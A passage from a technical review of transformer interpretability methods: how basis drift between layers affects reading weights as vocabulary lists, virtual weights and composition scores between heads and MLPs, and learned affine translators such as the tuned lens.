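The algebra is valid at every layer and in any basis, even if E is a random matrix, as long as E has a right inverse. Only the claim that Eᵀh is a meaningful list of tokens at layer l depends on a shared basis. Suppose layer l represents as Qh what the final layer represents as h, where Q is a rotation. A write column that means v in the final layer's basis is then Qv at layer l, and a correct reading would undo Q first, giving Eᵀv. Using the same E at every layer gives EᵀQv instead.

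Basis drift is less of a problem for interpreting weights that write to the residual stream. The skip connection carries a neuron's write column v unchanged to the end of the network, where the unembedding matrix Eᵀ multiplies it. Apart from the final normalisation, Eᵀv is therefore the neuron's direct effect on the logits, however much the basis drifts. Drift only makes Eᵀv an unreliable indicator of the neuron's effect on the layers in between.

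Weights that read from the stream lack this protection because they only multiply the stream vectors of their own layer. Those vectors match the embedding matrix at the bottom of the network, before any layer has changed them. Drift should therefore make read rows easiest to interpret near the bottom and write columns easiest near the top. An OV matrix both reads and writes, so a mismatch can occur on either side.

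### The evidence from GPT-2 and BERT

Dar and colleagues ran the 24-layer GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from the IMDB dataset. For each token and layer, they found the most active parameter vectors, such as the read rows of the neurons that responded most strongly, and pooled the top 100 tokens of each. They then measured how many of the layer's output vector's top 100 tokens were in that pool. For both attention and MLP weights, the overlap was higher than with randomly chosen output vectors.

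A mismatched matrix would probably pass this test too. A read row responds strongly when it points in a similar direction to the stream vector, and the output vector contains the write columns of the active neurons. Vectors that are similar before the projection tend to share top tokens after it, even if the matrix assigns the wrong tokens to both. A variant of the test compared the active parameters of every layer with the model's final stream vector, and the overlap was again higher than the random baseline. This comparison crosses layers, but the skip connection carries the write columns into the final vector, so some overlap is unavoidable for them.

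Dar and colleagues also compared each neuron's read row with its write column. In about 5% of neurons, the two shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, often on a topic such as months or organs. Two random lists of 100 tokens would share only 0.2 on average. The other 95% are not necessarily failures, since a neuron can detect one thing and promote another. This test has the same weakness as the first, because if a neuron's read row and write column point in similar directions, their lists will overlap under almost any matrix.

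The projection also helped to match layers between BERT models trained from different random seeds. Dar and colleagues projected each model's weights through that model's own embedding matrix, correlated every vector in one model with every vector in the other, and searched for the best one-to-one pairing of layers. Layers tended to pair with the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection the pairing looked random, as one would expect if separately trained models differ by a rotation. The projection evidently removes much of the difference between models, but it need not remove drift within a model. If the eighth layers of both models have drifted from their embeddings in the same way, their projections will still match. (An attempt to join two GPT-2 models through their embedding matrices worked in only 3 of 11 runs.)

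Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the resulting weight changes onto the vocabulary. Changes to the read rows and to the query, key and value matrices often gave words such as "masterpiece" or "incompetence", but changes to the write columns and the attention output matrices did not. Drift is an unlikely cause, because write columns should be easiest to interpret in the last layers. A simpler explanation is that a classifier had replaced the unembedding matrix. The model no longer predicted words, so training put little pressure on these weights to write in directions that stand for tokens.

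### Reading singular vectors

A matrix can also be read along directions other than its individual neurons. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix M as a sum of simple parts:

M = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part multiplies the input's component along v_i by a strength s_i and writes the result along u_i. If one of these directions lies in the residual stream, multiplying it by Eᵀ gives its word list. Elhelo and Geva (2024) note in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* that Millidge and Black used a language model to interpret such lists in 2022. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the decomposition to MLP weights as an alternative to training a separate explainer model.

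In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, most of the strongest directions give coherent lists. One head in layer 22 has a direction associated with fire, and deleting that direction lowered the probability of "fire" in a suitable prompt more than deleting the head's other directions did. Random matrices give no coherent lists, so a coherent list is some evidence that the direction and the embedding matrix fit together. An incoherent list could have many causes, including the decomposition itself. When two strengths are nearly equal, almost any rotation of the two directions fits the matrix equally well, so their word lists are largely arbitrary.

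Hand labelling of the MLP input matrices found more readable directions in later layers, and few below about layer 5. If the residual stream moved steadily away from the embedding, the weights that read from it should instead become less readable in later layers. One possible explanation is that the first layer already changes the basis sharply, which would affect the weights that read from the stream in every later layer. Another is that a direction counted as readable only if most of its top tokens shared a theme, so an early direction that detects a single token would fail even if that token came top of its list.

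### Tests on larger models

Elhelo and Geva applied the projection to every attention head in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. For models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, they used the input embedding E on the reading side and the unembedding matrix W_U on the writing side, which gives W_U W_OV E. They scored each head on 20 relations, such as country to capital. A head's score is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, for which the second token ranks near the top of the head's table entries for the first.

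To check the scores, they ran the models on short prompts and measured which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.85 for matching a country to its capital, but only 0.44 for matching a work to its location. The correlation for finding a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. Both measurements use the unembedding matrix on the writing side, so the correlation mainly tests the reading side, where the scores use a token's embedding in place of the stream vector that reaches the head.

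Removing heads is a better test because it involves no projection. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores from Pythia 12B, its accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads left it at 95%, and removing the capital heads did not hurt performance on control tasks. Accuracy often fell less in the Llama models. This is good evidence that the readings identify heads that matter, although it can't show how many relevant heads they miss.

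The readings also depended on depth. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern in the strongest token pairs of 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. In a human check, it was right about whether a pattern existed 80% of the time. Drift could produce this result, because early heads write far from the unembedding matrix and late heads read far from the input embedding. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features that no pair of tokens can express, which would explain the early layers equally well.

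Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of neurons and of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a stream vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They multiplied each feature's vector by the unembedding matrix and had a language model summarise the top and bottom tokens. They then amplified the feature while the model generated text, and asked a judge which of three texts fitted the description. For features of Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions based on texts that activate the feature and 33% expected from guessing. The score rose gradually from early to later layers.

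A third kind of description helps test the role of drift. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified features and recorded which tokens' logits changed most, so the later layers had a chance to process each feature. If the later layers gave early directions a very different meaning, these descriptions should score much higher than the direct projection. On average they scored slightly lower, at 54.9%, though that average could hide a difference in the early layers.

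The direct projection was less successful at describing what activates a feature. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, sentences written to fit a projection-based description activated the neuron more than unrelated sentences did in 71.2% of cases, compared with 85.6% for descriptions based on activating texts. Much of this gap may arise because a feature can promote tokens unrelated to the inputs that activate it. One feature responded to mentions of political events but promoted words for days, weeks and months. Both descriptions are correct, but the list of promoted tokens would be a poor guide to the inputs.

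### Reading the input side

*Circuit Insights* describes features from their weights using a method called WeightLens. The method works on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with features that are easier to name than neurons. For each feature, WeightLens multiplies the input weights by the input embedding matrix, collects the tokens with unusually high scores, and adds tokens inherited from strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

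Many features in early layers responded reliably to specific tokens. In Gemma and Llama, such features became rarer in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. In these models, word lists therefore describe the reading side best in early layers, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they describe the writing side best in late layers. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would the normal division of work between layers, since early layers process the input tokens and late layers determine the output token.

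*Circuit Insights* provides some evidence for the second explanation. Where WeightLens found no description, descriptions based on activating texts also did badly, even though they don't assume a shared basis. Most of these features probably depend on context, so no list of single tokens could describe them well. GPT-2 showed no dip in the middle layers. *Circuit Insights* suggests that the newer models' method of encoding position may be responsible. Sharing one matrix between input and output can't explain the difference, because all three models do so. (*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the Llama-3.2 family among the models that share it.)

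### Failures with other causes

A word list can only capture features that can be described with tokens. Elhelo and Geva say their method is likely to miss, for example, idioms and features that track position, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same point about position. Translating the weights into another layer's basis would not help, because the vocabulary would still have no token for "fifth word in the sentence".

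Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so their top tokens are a mixture. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tries to separate them with a method called ROTATE. It searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector whose token scores have a few extreme values and are otherwise flat, on the theory that such directions stand for a single concept. After finding one, it masks the tokens responsible and searches again, 50 times in all. (The rotations it learns apply to individual weight vectors and have nothing to do with drift between layers.)

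To test each direction's description, a language model wrote sentences that matched it and sentences that did not. The table gives the share of descriptions whose matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 25% |
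| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 20% |

A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the neuron's top tokens and masks them, did no better than chance on Gemma. The mixture of concepts in each neuron can explain why one method worked and the other failed. Drift cannot, because both methods use the same unembedding matrix. The scores in the table don't measure the word lists alone, because the language model that wrote the descriptions was also given texts that activated each direction.

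The results also depend on how token pairs are ranked. Dar and colleagues read an OV matrix by taking the highest-scoring token pairs in the whole table. Elhelo and Geva object that this favours tokens with long embedding vectors and may cover only a few input tokens. They instead select the tokens whose embeddings the head lengthens most, relative to their original length, and list what each one maps to. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs from the two procedures overlapped by only 1% on average. A reader could easily mistake this difference in ranking method for evidence about the model.

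Some early results also relied on selected examples. Dar and colleagues chose which of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads to present, and their examples of heads that complete words and phrases come from layers 19 to 21 of 24. They show that readable heads exist, but not how common they are or whether early heads are readable. Elhelo and Geva's more informative survey of every head identified all the name-copying and capital-finding heads that earlier studies had found in two GPT-2 models, along with dozens of others that do similar things.

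GPT-2 is a favourable case for reading weights as words. Dar and colleagues chose it partly because its output step is a single matrix multiplication, whereas BERT applies a nonlinear layer first. GPT-2 also uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so the derivation doesn't have to choose between two. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* relies on a shared matrix to justify reading layer 4 of Gemma. But sharing the matrix only guarantees a match at the two ends of the network, and layer 4 comes after the large change made by the first layer.

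The shared matrix also suits the output better than the input. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared shared matrices with the separate matrices of similar models. The shared ones were more like unembedding matrices than input embeddings, because the training signal from the output dominates early in training. Strengthening the signal from the input reduced this bias. Results from GPT-2 may therefore make the output vocabulary seem more natural for the whole network than it would be in a model with separate matrices.

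Many large models now have separate input embedding and unembedding matrices, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings*. The step E E' = I works equally well with either matrix, but the two give different word lists for the same weights. The input embedding is clearly the right choice for a read row in the first layer, and the unembedding matrix is clearly the right choice for a write column in the last layer. There is no algebraic reason to prefer either for a read row halfway through the network.

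## Are products of weights from distant layers still meaningful?

Two components of a transformer can be connected even if no weight matrix runs directly between them. Suppose an earlier component writes to the residual stream through an output matrix W_out, and a later one reads from it through an input matrix W_in. Elhage and colleagues define the virtual weight between them as the product

W_in W_out

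The virtual weight between two MLP neurons is a single number, the inner product of the later neuron's read row and the earlier neuron's write column. If the earlier neuron writes (2, 1) and the later one reads (1, −1), the virtual weight is 1. Leaving normalisation aside, each unit of activation in the earlier neuron adds 1 to the later neuron's input. Every pair of layers has virtual weights, even layers as far apart as 3 and 20.

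Taking the product assumes that both matrices use the same coordinates, which researchers usually take for granted. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls the residual stream "a common coordinate system for both activation-space and parameter-space analysis". This is right in the sense that the skip connections pass every write on unchanged, so the vector that layer 3 wrote reaches layer 20 as one term in a sum. But the layers in between also respond to that vector and add their responses to the same sum.

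### The direct path and the indirect ones

Suppose the earlier component's activations change by a small amount a. The stream then changes by W_out a. The next layer computes h + F(h), so it passes this change on and adds its own response, J_1 W_out a. Here J_1 is the derivative of F, a matrix of how much each coordinate of the layer's output changes when each coordinate of its input changes slightly. The change after this layer is therefore (I + J_1) W_out a. Every further layer multiplies it by another factor of the same kind. With k layers in between, the total effect on the later component's input is, to first order,

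W_in (I + J_k) … (I + J_1) W_out

Multiplying out the brackets gives

W_in W_out + Σ W_in J_i W_out + Σ W_in J_j J_i W_out + …

where j is a later layer than i. The term W_in W_out is the virtual weight. It is the effect along the direct path, which bypasses all the layers in between, while every other term belongs to a path through one or more of them. Elhage and colleagues call this way of rewriting a stack of layers path expansion. (Attention moves information between token positions, so an indirect path can also end at a different position from where it began. The direct path can't.)

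A virtual weight therefore still describes the direct effect of an earlier component on a later one, even if the basis drifts between them. Apart from normalisation, the direct term is W_in W_out for every text, whatever the layers in between do. But if those layers re-encode or erase what the earlier component wrote, the indirect terms can be as large as the direct term or cancel it, so the virtual weight is a poor guide to the earlier component's total influence.

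A researcher could in principle add the indirect terms, but 16 layers lie between layers 3 and 20, which gives 2^16 (65,536) paths even if each layer counts as a single unit. The matrices J also depend on the text, because the text determines where the heads attend and which neurons are active. Elhage and colleagues could expand models without MLPs exactly once they fixed the attention patterns, but they note that the nonlinearity in MLP layers rules out the same treatment.

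Small indirect terms can also add up. If each layer's response to the change is at most 5% as long as the change itself, the indirect terms amount to at most 16% of the original write after three layers and at most 165% after 20. The earlier finding that most layers change the stream only a little doesn't guarantee that these responses are small. That finding concerns F(h), whereas J measures how strongly a layer reacts to one particular direction, and a layer can react strongly to a direction that makes up very little of the stream.

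### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an early neuron writes (1, 0). A middle layer reads the horizontal coordinate, x, and writes (−x, x), which moves the content from the horizontal axis to the vertical one. Later layers receive (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1).

A later neuron that reads (0, 1) has a virtual weight of 0 with the early neuron, but the early neuron's true effect on it is 1, all through the middle layer. Another later neuron that reads (1, 0) has a virtual weight of 1, but the path through the middle layer contributes −1, so the true effect is 0.

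The virtual weights would be the same whatever the middle layer did:

| Middle layer | What later layers receive | True effect on reader of (0, 1), virtual weight 0 | True effect on reader of (1, 0), virtual weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the content to the other axis | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Erases the content | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the content | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

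Strictly defined, basis drift includes moving the content but not copying or erasing it. But copying also makes a virtual weight of 0 misleading, and erasing makes a virtual weight of 1 misleading. So a virtual weight's failure to predict an effect is not evidence that the basis has changed.

In this example, the true effects can be computed from the weights because the middle layer is linear. The middle layer's virtual weight with the early neuron is 1, and its virtual weights with the two later neurons are 1 and −1. Multiplying the virtual weights along each path through the middle layer and adding the direct term gives the early neuron's true effect on each later neuron.

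Real drift is more gradual. The vectors for mathematical concepts, described earlier, had a cosine of about 0.89 between adjacent layers. If every layer turned a concept's direction towards a dimension it had not used before, these cosines would multiply, giving 0.63 after four layers (the measured values were 0.58 to 0.79) and 0.10 after 20. If one neuron writes the concept in its early direction, another reads it in its later direction, and the layers in between preserve its strength, the virtual weight would capture roughly 60% of the true effect across four layers and 10% across 20. By this estimate, virtual weights are a reasonable guide over short distances but a bad one over long distances, at least for content that drifts as these concepts do.

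### What normalisation changes

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) notes that virtual weights in ordinary transformers describe interactions only up to the rescaling applied by normalisation, which depends on the text.

The rescaling does little harm when a researcher ranks components by how strongly they feed a given neuron per unit of activation. Their writes all reach the neuron in the same vector, so normalisation divides them by the same number and their order stays the same. The rescaling matters more when comparing readers at different depths. In Oskin's small models, the stream grew by a factor of 1.59 between layers 1 and 6, so with equal virtual weights, a write has only 63% of the effect at layer 6 that it would have at layer 1.

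Normalisation also lets a component affect a later one when the virtual weight between them is zero. If the earlier component's write lengthens the stream vector, normalisation divides by a larger number, which weakens every other signal the later component receives. This effect should usually be small, because most updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream vector and barely lengthen it.

### Scoring pairs of attention heads

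For attention heads, a virtual weight is a whole matrix, so researchers summarise it by its size. An earlier head writes to the stream through its OV matrix. A later head can use the result in three ways: in its queries, which determine what it looks for; in its keys, which determine what other positions can find; or in its values, which determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and score them as

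Q-composition = ‖QK_2ᵀ OV_1‖ / (‖QK_2‖ ‖OV_1‖)

K-composition = ‖QK_2 OV_1‖ / (‖QK_2‖ ‖OV_1‖)

V-composition = ‖OV_2 OV_1‖ / (‖OV_2‖ ‖OV_1‖)

where 1 is the earlier head, 2 is the later head, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Unrelated heads don't score zero. If their directions are random relative to one another, the score is about 1/√d, or 0.036 in the smallest GPT-2, and Elhage and colleagues subtract a random baseline of this kind. If the basis turned between two heads until their directions had nothing in common, their score would fall to about the same level.

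Dividing by the norms makes the score measure how well two heads' directions match, regardless of how strong the heads are. The score also discards the sign, so a head that reads another's output to delete it scores as highly as one that reads it to use it.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues used these scores to explain induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". In a two-layer model without MLPs, they found strong K-composition between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token.

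The weights suggested a mechanism in which the first-layer head records, at each position, which token came just before. The second-layer head uses this record in its keys, so when the current token is "A", it attends to the position just after the earlier "A" and copies the token there, which is "B".

If this explanation is right, the product of weights along the path must also match each token with itself, not just be large. Such a matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that it maps combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both this matching and the copying step. They also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

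A software bug distorted the published scores, so the original diagram showed mainly the kind of composition that induction heads need. The corrected scores confirmed the connection to the previous-token head, but also showed that two of the induction heads compose with another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether V-composition mattered in this model. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model repeatedly with those patterns fixed, each time letting information pass through one more head in sequence. Paths through two heads improved the model's predictions only slightly, but the researchers expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

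*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during training. Scores between the heads that became previous-token heads and those that became induction heads rose while the induction circuit formed. The induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads later fell.

These results show that a product of weights can reveal a real mechanism, but they can't show that such products stay meaningful under drift. In a two-layer model without MLPs, no other component lies between the two heads, so the direct path is the only one. Deeper models provide a better test.

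### Heads that communicate across several layers

The most detailed test in a deeper model examines a circuit in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had traced by running the model. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) detects that "John" has appeared twice. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about the repetition. Head 9.9, a mover head, copies names into the prediction. The signal makes it attend less to the first "John", so it copies "Mary".

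Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested whether the weights alone reveal these connections. Pairs of heads that interact in this circuit didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs.

A simple calculation suggests why. Each head in GPT-2 small works with 64 dimensions. Suppose two heads use all of theirs equally strongly, share one, and are otherwise unrelated. Their composition score is 0.039, compared with 0.036 for unrelated heads. Scores also vary between heads for other reasons, which can easily hide such a small difference. Scoring only the earlier head's shared dimension against the later head gives 0.125, while the baseline is still 0.036.

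Merullo and colleagues similarly used the singular value decomposition to split each head into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored the components separately. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average with the mover head. Two components of head 3.0 stood out in the same way with the inhibition heads, which are at least four layers later. Drift can't be the main reason the whole-head scores failed, because the component scores used the same weights from the same layers.

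They then intervened on the components:

- They deleted the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head at a time. This generally reduced the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", by 7–14%. Editing head 7.3 had little effect.
- Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head left an inhibition score of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the unmodified model. Keeping each head's strongest component instead left only 0.04, so the connection to the mover head was a much better guide than strength.
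- Replacing a head's output with a multiple of one component's direction switched the mover head's attention between the first and second names. The signal therefore encodes a position in the text, regardless of which name is there.
- Swapping the signal between pairs of nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and made it choose the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%.

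Merullo and colleagues also asked the model which item was missing from the second of two shopping lists. Moving the model's state within the space of three inhibition components raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The intervention used the position of the correct answer, so it shows that these directions control which item the model selects, but not that the model could find the right setting by itself.

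Deleting or replacing a head's output affects every path from that head, whereas the composition score measures only the direct path. The agreement between the two methods suggests that the few layers between the inhibition heads and the mover head leave the signal mostly intact. For the longer gap, from layer 3 to layers 7 and 8, Merullo and colleagues inserted the signal just before the inhibition heads. The heads in layers 7 and 8 responded appropriately to the direction in which a layer 3 head writes, which is good evidence that this direction keeps its meaning across the gap. Because the insertion bypassed the layers in between, it can't show that the original signal survives them.

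The failures didn't follow the distance between layers either. Merullo and colleagues found no standout component between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, though drift should do the least harm between neighbouring layers. The connection between these heads may instead be spread over many components.

These tests all started from interactions that earlier work had found. A search for new connections to the mover head gave a less clear result. The strongest connection came from head 8.3, which attends to plausible continuations of the text, such as from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork". Deleting the component responsible changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so the head evidently plays a different role. Adding a large multiple of the component's direction to the stream shifted the mover head's attention slightly on average, but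 the effect was inconsistent across texts. A high score can therefore help researchers choose which components to study, but may not predict the effect of intervening on them.

The same connection can also be useful for one task and nearly useless for another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the name task with questions about the colours of objects in GPT-2 medium. About 78% of the important heads were the same. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the name task changed what the heads sent through the weights connecting them, but not the weights themselves. This raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit.

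Applying the scores to newer models is harder. Many use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A head then has no single QK matrix, because the product depends on the distance between the two tokens. This rotation happens inside the head and is unrelated to basis drift. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately, but didn't try it. They found a similar inhibition head in Pythia-160m that communicated mainly through one component.

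### Later layers that erase earlier output

Limited space in the residual stream could plausibly explain the hints of "memory management" that Elhage and colleagues reported. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so components have to share directions. Deleting information that no later layer uses would free space for other information.

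Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked how much of a head's output b remained in the stream vector a at each depth, using the ratio

a · b / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer. After the attention heads of the third layer had written to the stream, it was 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output, and together they typically cancelled about 91% of it.

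The later heads might have been writing in that direction regardless of the first head's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues removed that output from what the six heads read through their values, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were reading the first head's output and writing its negative.

In the path expansion, the third layer adds about −0.9u in response to the first head's output u, so components in the fourth layer receive only a tenth of it. Their virtual weights with the first head would therefore overstate that head's influence roughly tenfold, even though no direction has changed its meaning. The erasure happens through V-composition, so a researcher could in principle detect it by also multiplying the weights of the six heads with those of the first, provided they kept the sign, which the composition score discards.

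Erasure also matters for the direct effects on the logits described in the previous section, because these are virtual weights with the unembedding matrix as the reader. When Janiak and colleagues attributed the model's preference between its top two predictions to individual heads, the first head's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' response to it. In one prompt, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its attributed contribution was the same when its input came from unrelated texts, so it wasn't using the prompt to make the prediction.

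It is uncertain how common this is, since Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a small transformer that predicts the next vector in a numerical sequence. Heads in its first layer push the output towards the right answer and heads in its third layer push against it, which the paper interprets as correcting an overestimate. This is weaker evidence of erasure, because later heads can oppose an earlier head's output without reading it.

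### Large products that do nothing useful

When components share directions, some virtual weights will be large by chance. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.06, but among the 17 million pairs formed by two sets of 4,096 directions, a few overlap by more than 0.3.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the consequences in a transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has one layer and no normalisation, so neither drift between layers nor rescaling can explain the results. The largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It survives training because other paths usually outweigh it, and because removing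 it would require altering directions that the model uses for other purposes.

Turner and colleagues expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its 2.9 million parameters, using learned features in place of neurons. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the model's output, averaged over real text. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction error by 0.01 nats, from about 3.3, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised the error far more. Size was still sometimes informative. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the characters one would expect.

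Finding out which large virtual weights matter required running the model on text, which loses part of the appeal of interpreting weights alone. Drift would make these weights harder to identify, because it shrinks the virtual weights of real connections between distant layers while chance overlaps stay as large as before.

### Virtual weights as the edges of circuits

Much recent work describes a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output, and a circuit is a small set of edges sufficient for a particular behaviour. Tan and colleagues use virtual weights to explain edges. An edge from component i to a later MLP corresponds to the product of the MLP's input matrix and i's output matrix. A later attention head has three such products, one each for its queries, keys and values.

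They also adapted a method that scores edges using features computed from the weights. In a typical case among 16 test cases with known circuits, a randomly chosen circuit edge had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. The method learns how to use the features by running each model with some edges disabled, so this result isn't purely weight-based. The test models were also partly artificial and had no normalisation, so their virtual weights were exact.

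Even exact virtual weights can't always be judged one at a time. Tan and colleagues show that when two edges enter the same component, the effect of changing one can depend on the other. For example, two inputs to a neuron with a threshold may each be too weak to activate it alone but strong enough together. The virtual weights correctly give what each one adds to the neuron's total input, but the change in the neuron's output isn't the sum of their separate effects.

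In ordinary models, a behaviour may also lack a single correct circuit to compare the weights with. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in the sequence. Their method replaces the message along one edge at a time and removes edges whose replacement makes little difference. This tests the direct path, since the earlier component's output still reaches all the other components. Repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different circuits that performed the same computation. An edge's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that its virtual weight is unimportant.

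Edges with little individual effect can also have a large combined effect. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the components in a circuit, the circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the edges their method had selected.

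## How do learned affine translators work, and how faithful are they?

Basis drift would matter less if researchers could convert vectors from one layer's basis to another's. An affine translator is meant to do this by multiplying a vector h by a learned matrix A and adding a learned offset b. Researchers have mostly tried translators on activations, where they can compare the result with what the model goes on to do. The case for using translators on weights depends on how well they work on activations.

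### Training the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens by repairing the logit lens in two steps. They first let a learned constant for each layer stand in for the later updates, which the logit lens leaves out. They then added a matrix to convert the layer's vectors into the form the unembedding matrix expects:

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

Every layer has its own A and b, but all of them share the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

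To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues ran the model on ordinary text and adjusted A and b until the lens's next-token probabilities matched the model's final ones as closely as possible. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability the model finally gives to token i, and q_i is the lens's probability for the same token. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The model's weights don't change during training. The target is the model's output rather than the token that really comes next in the text, so the translators have no incentive to learn anything about language that the model hasn't learned.

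Each translator starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens. A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on eight A40 GPUs. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer instead took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions. In Pythia 12B, each of these matrices would have about ten times as many entries as a translator's matrix.

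Translators can also still work after some fine-tuning of the model. Belrose and colleagues copied the translators of LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and compared them with translators trained on Vicuna. On general text, the copied translators diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the ones trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, the two did not differ significantly.

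### What the translators fixed

The logit lens had failed on several model families. On one passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and it also did badly on BLOOM and OPT 125M. Nostalgebraist had tried keeping the model's last layer in the lens, but this only partly helped with GPT-Neo. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens on every model Belrose and colleagues tested. For BLOOM 560M, it did so whether or not they kept the last layer.

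Even where the logit lens works, it is systematically biased toward some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over a dataset and calculating the KL divergence from the model's own average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens was far less biased.

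The bias matters because researchers like to interpret successive readouts as a model revising its prediction in light of new evidence. If the early readouts always give certain tokens too little probability, some of the later changes are predictable and have nothing to do with the text.

The training objective rewards both improvements, so they are limited evidence of faithfulness. A lens that returned the model's average token probabilities for every input would have no bias. Better next-token prediction is a more demanding test, because it requires readouts that fit the particular text. But it doesn't show whether the prediction was already in the vector or the translator computed it.

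### Regression between any two layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a simpler translator at about the same time. For an earlier layer l and any later layer m, they find the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖A h_l − h_m‖²

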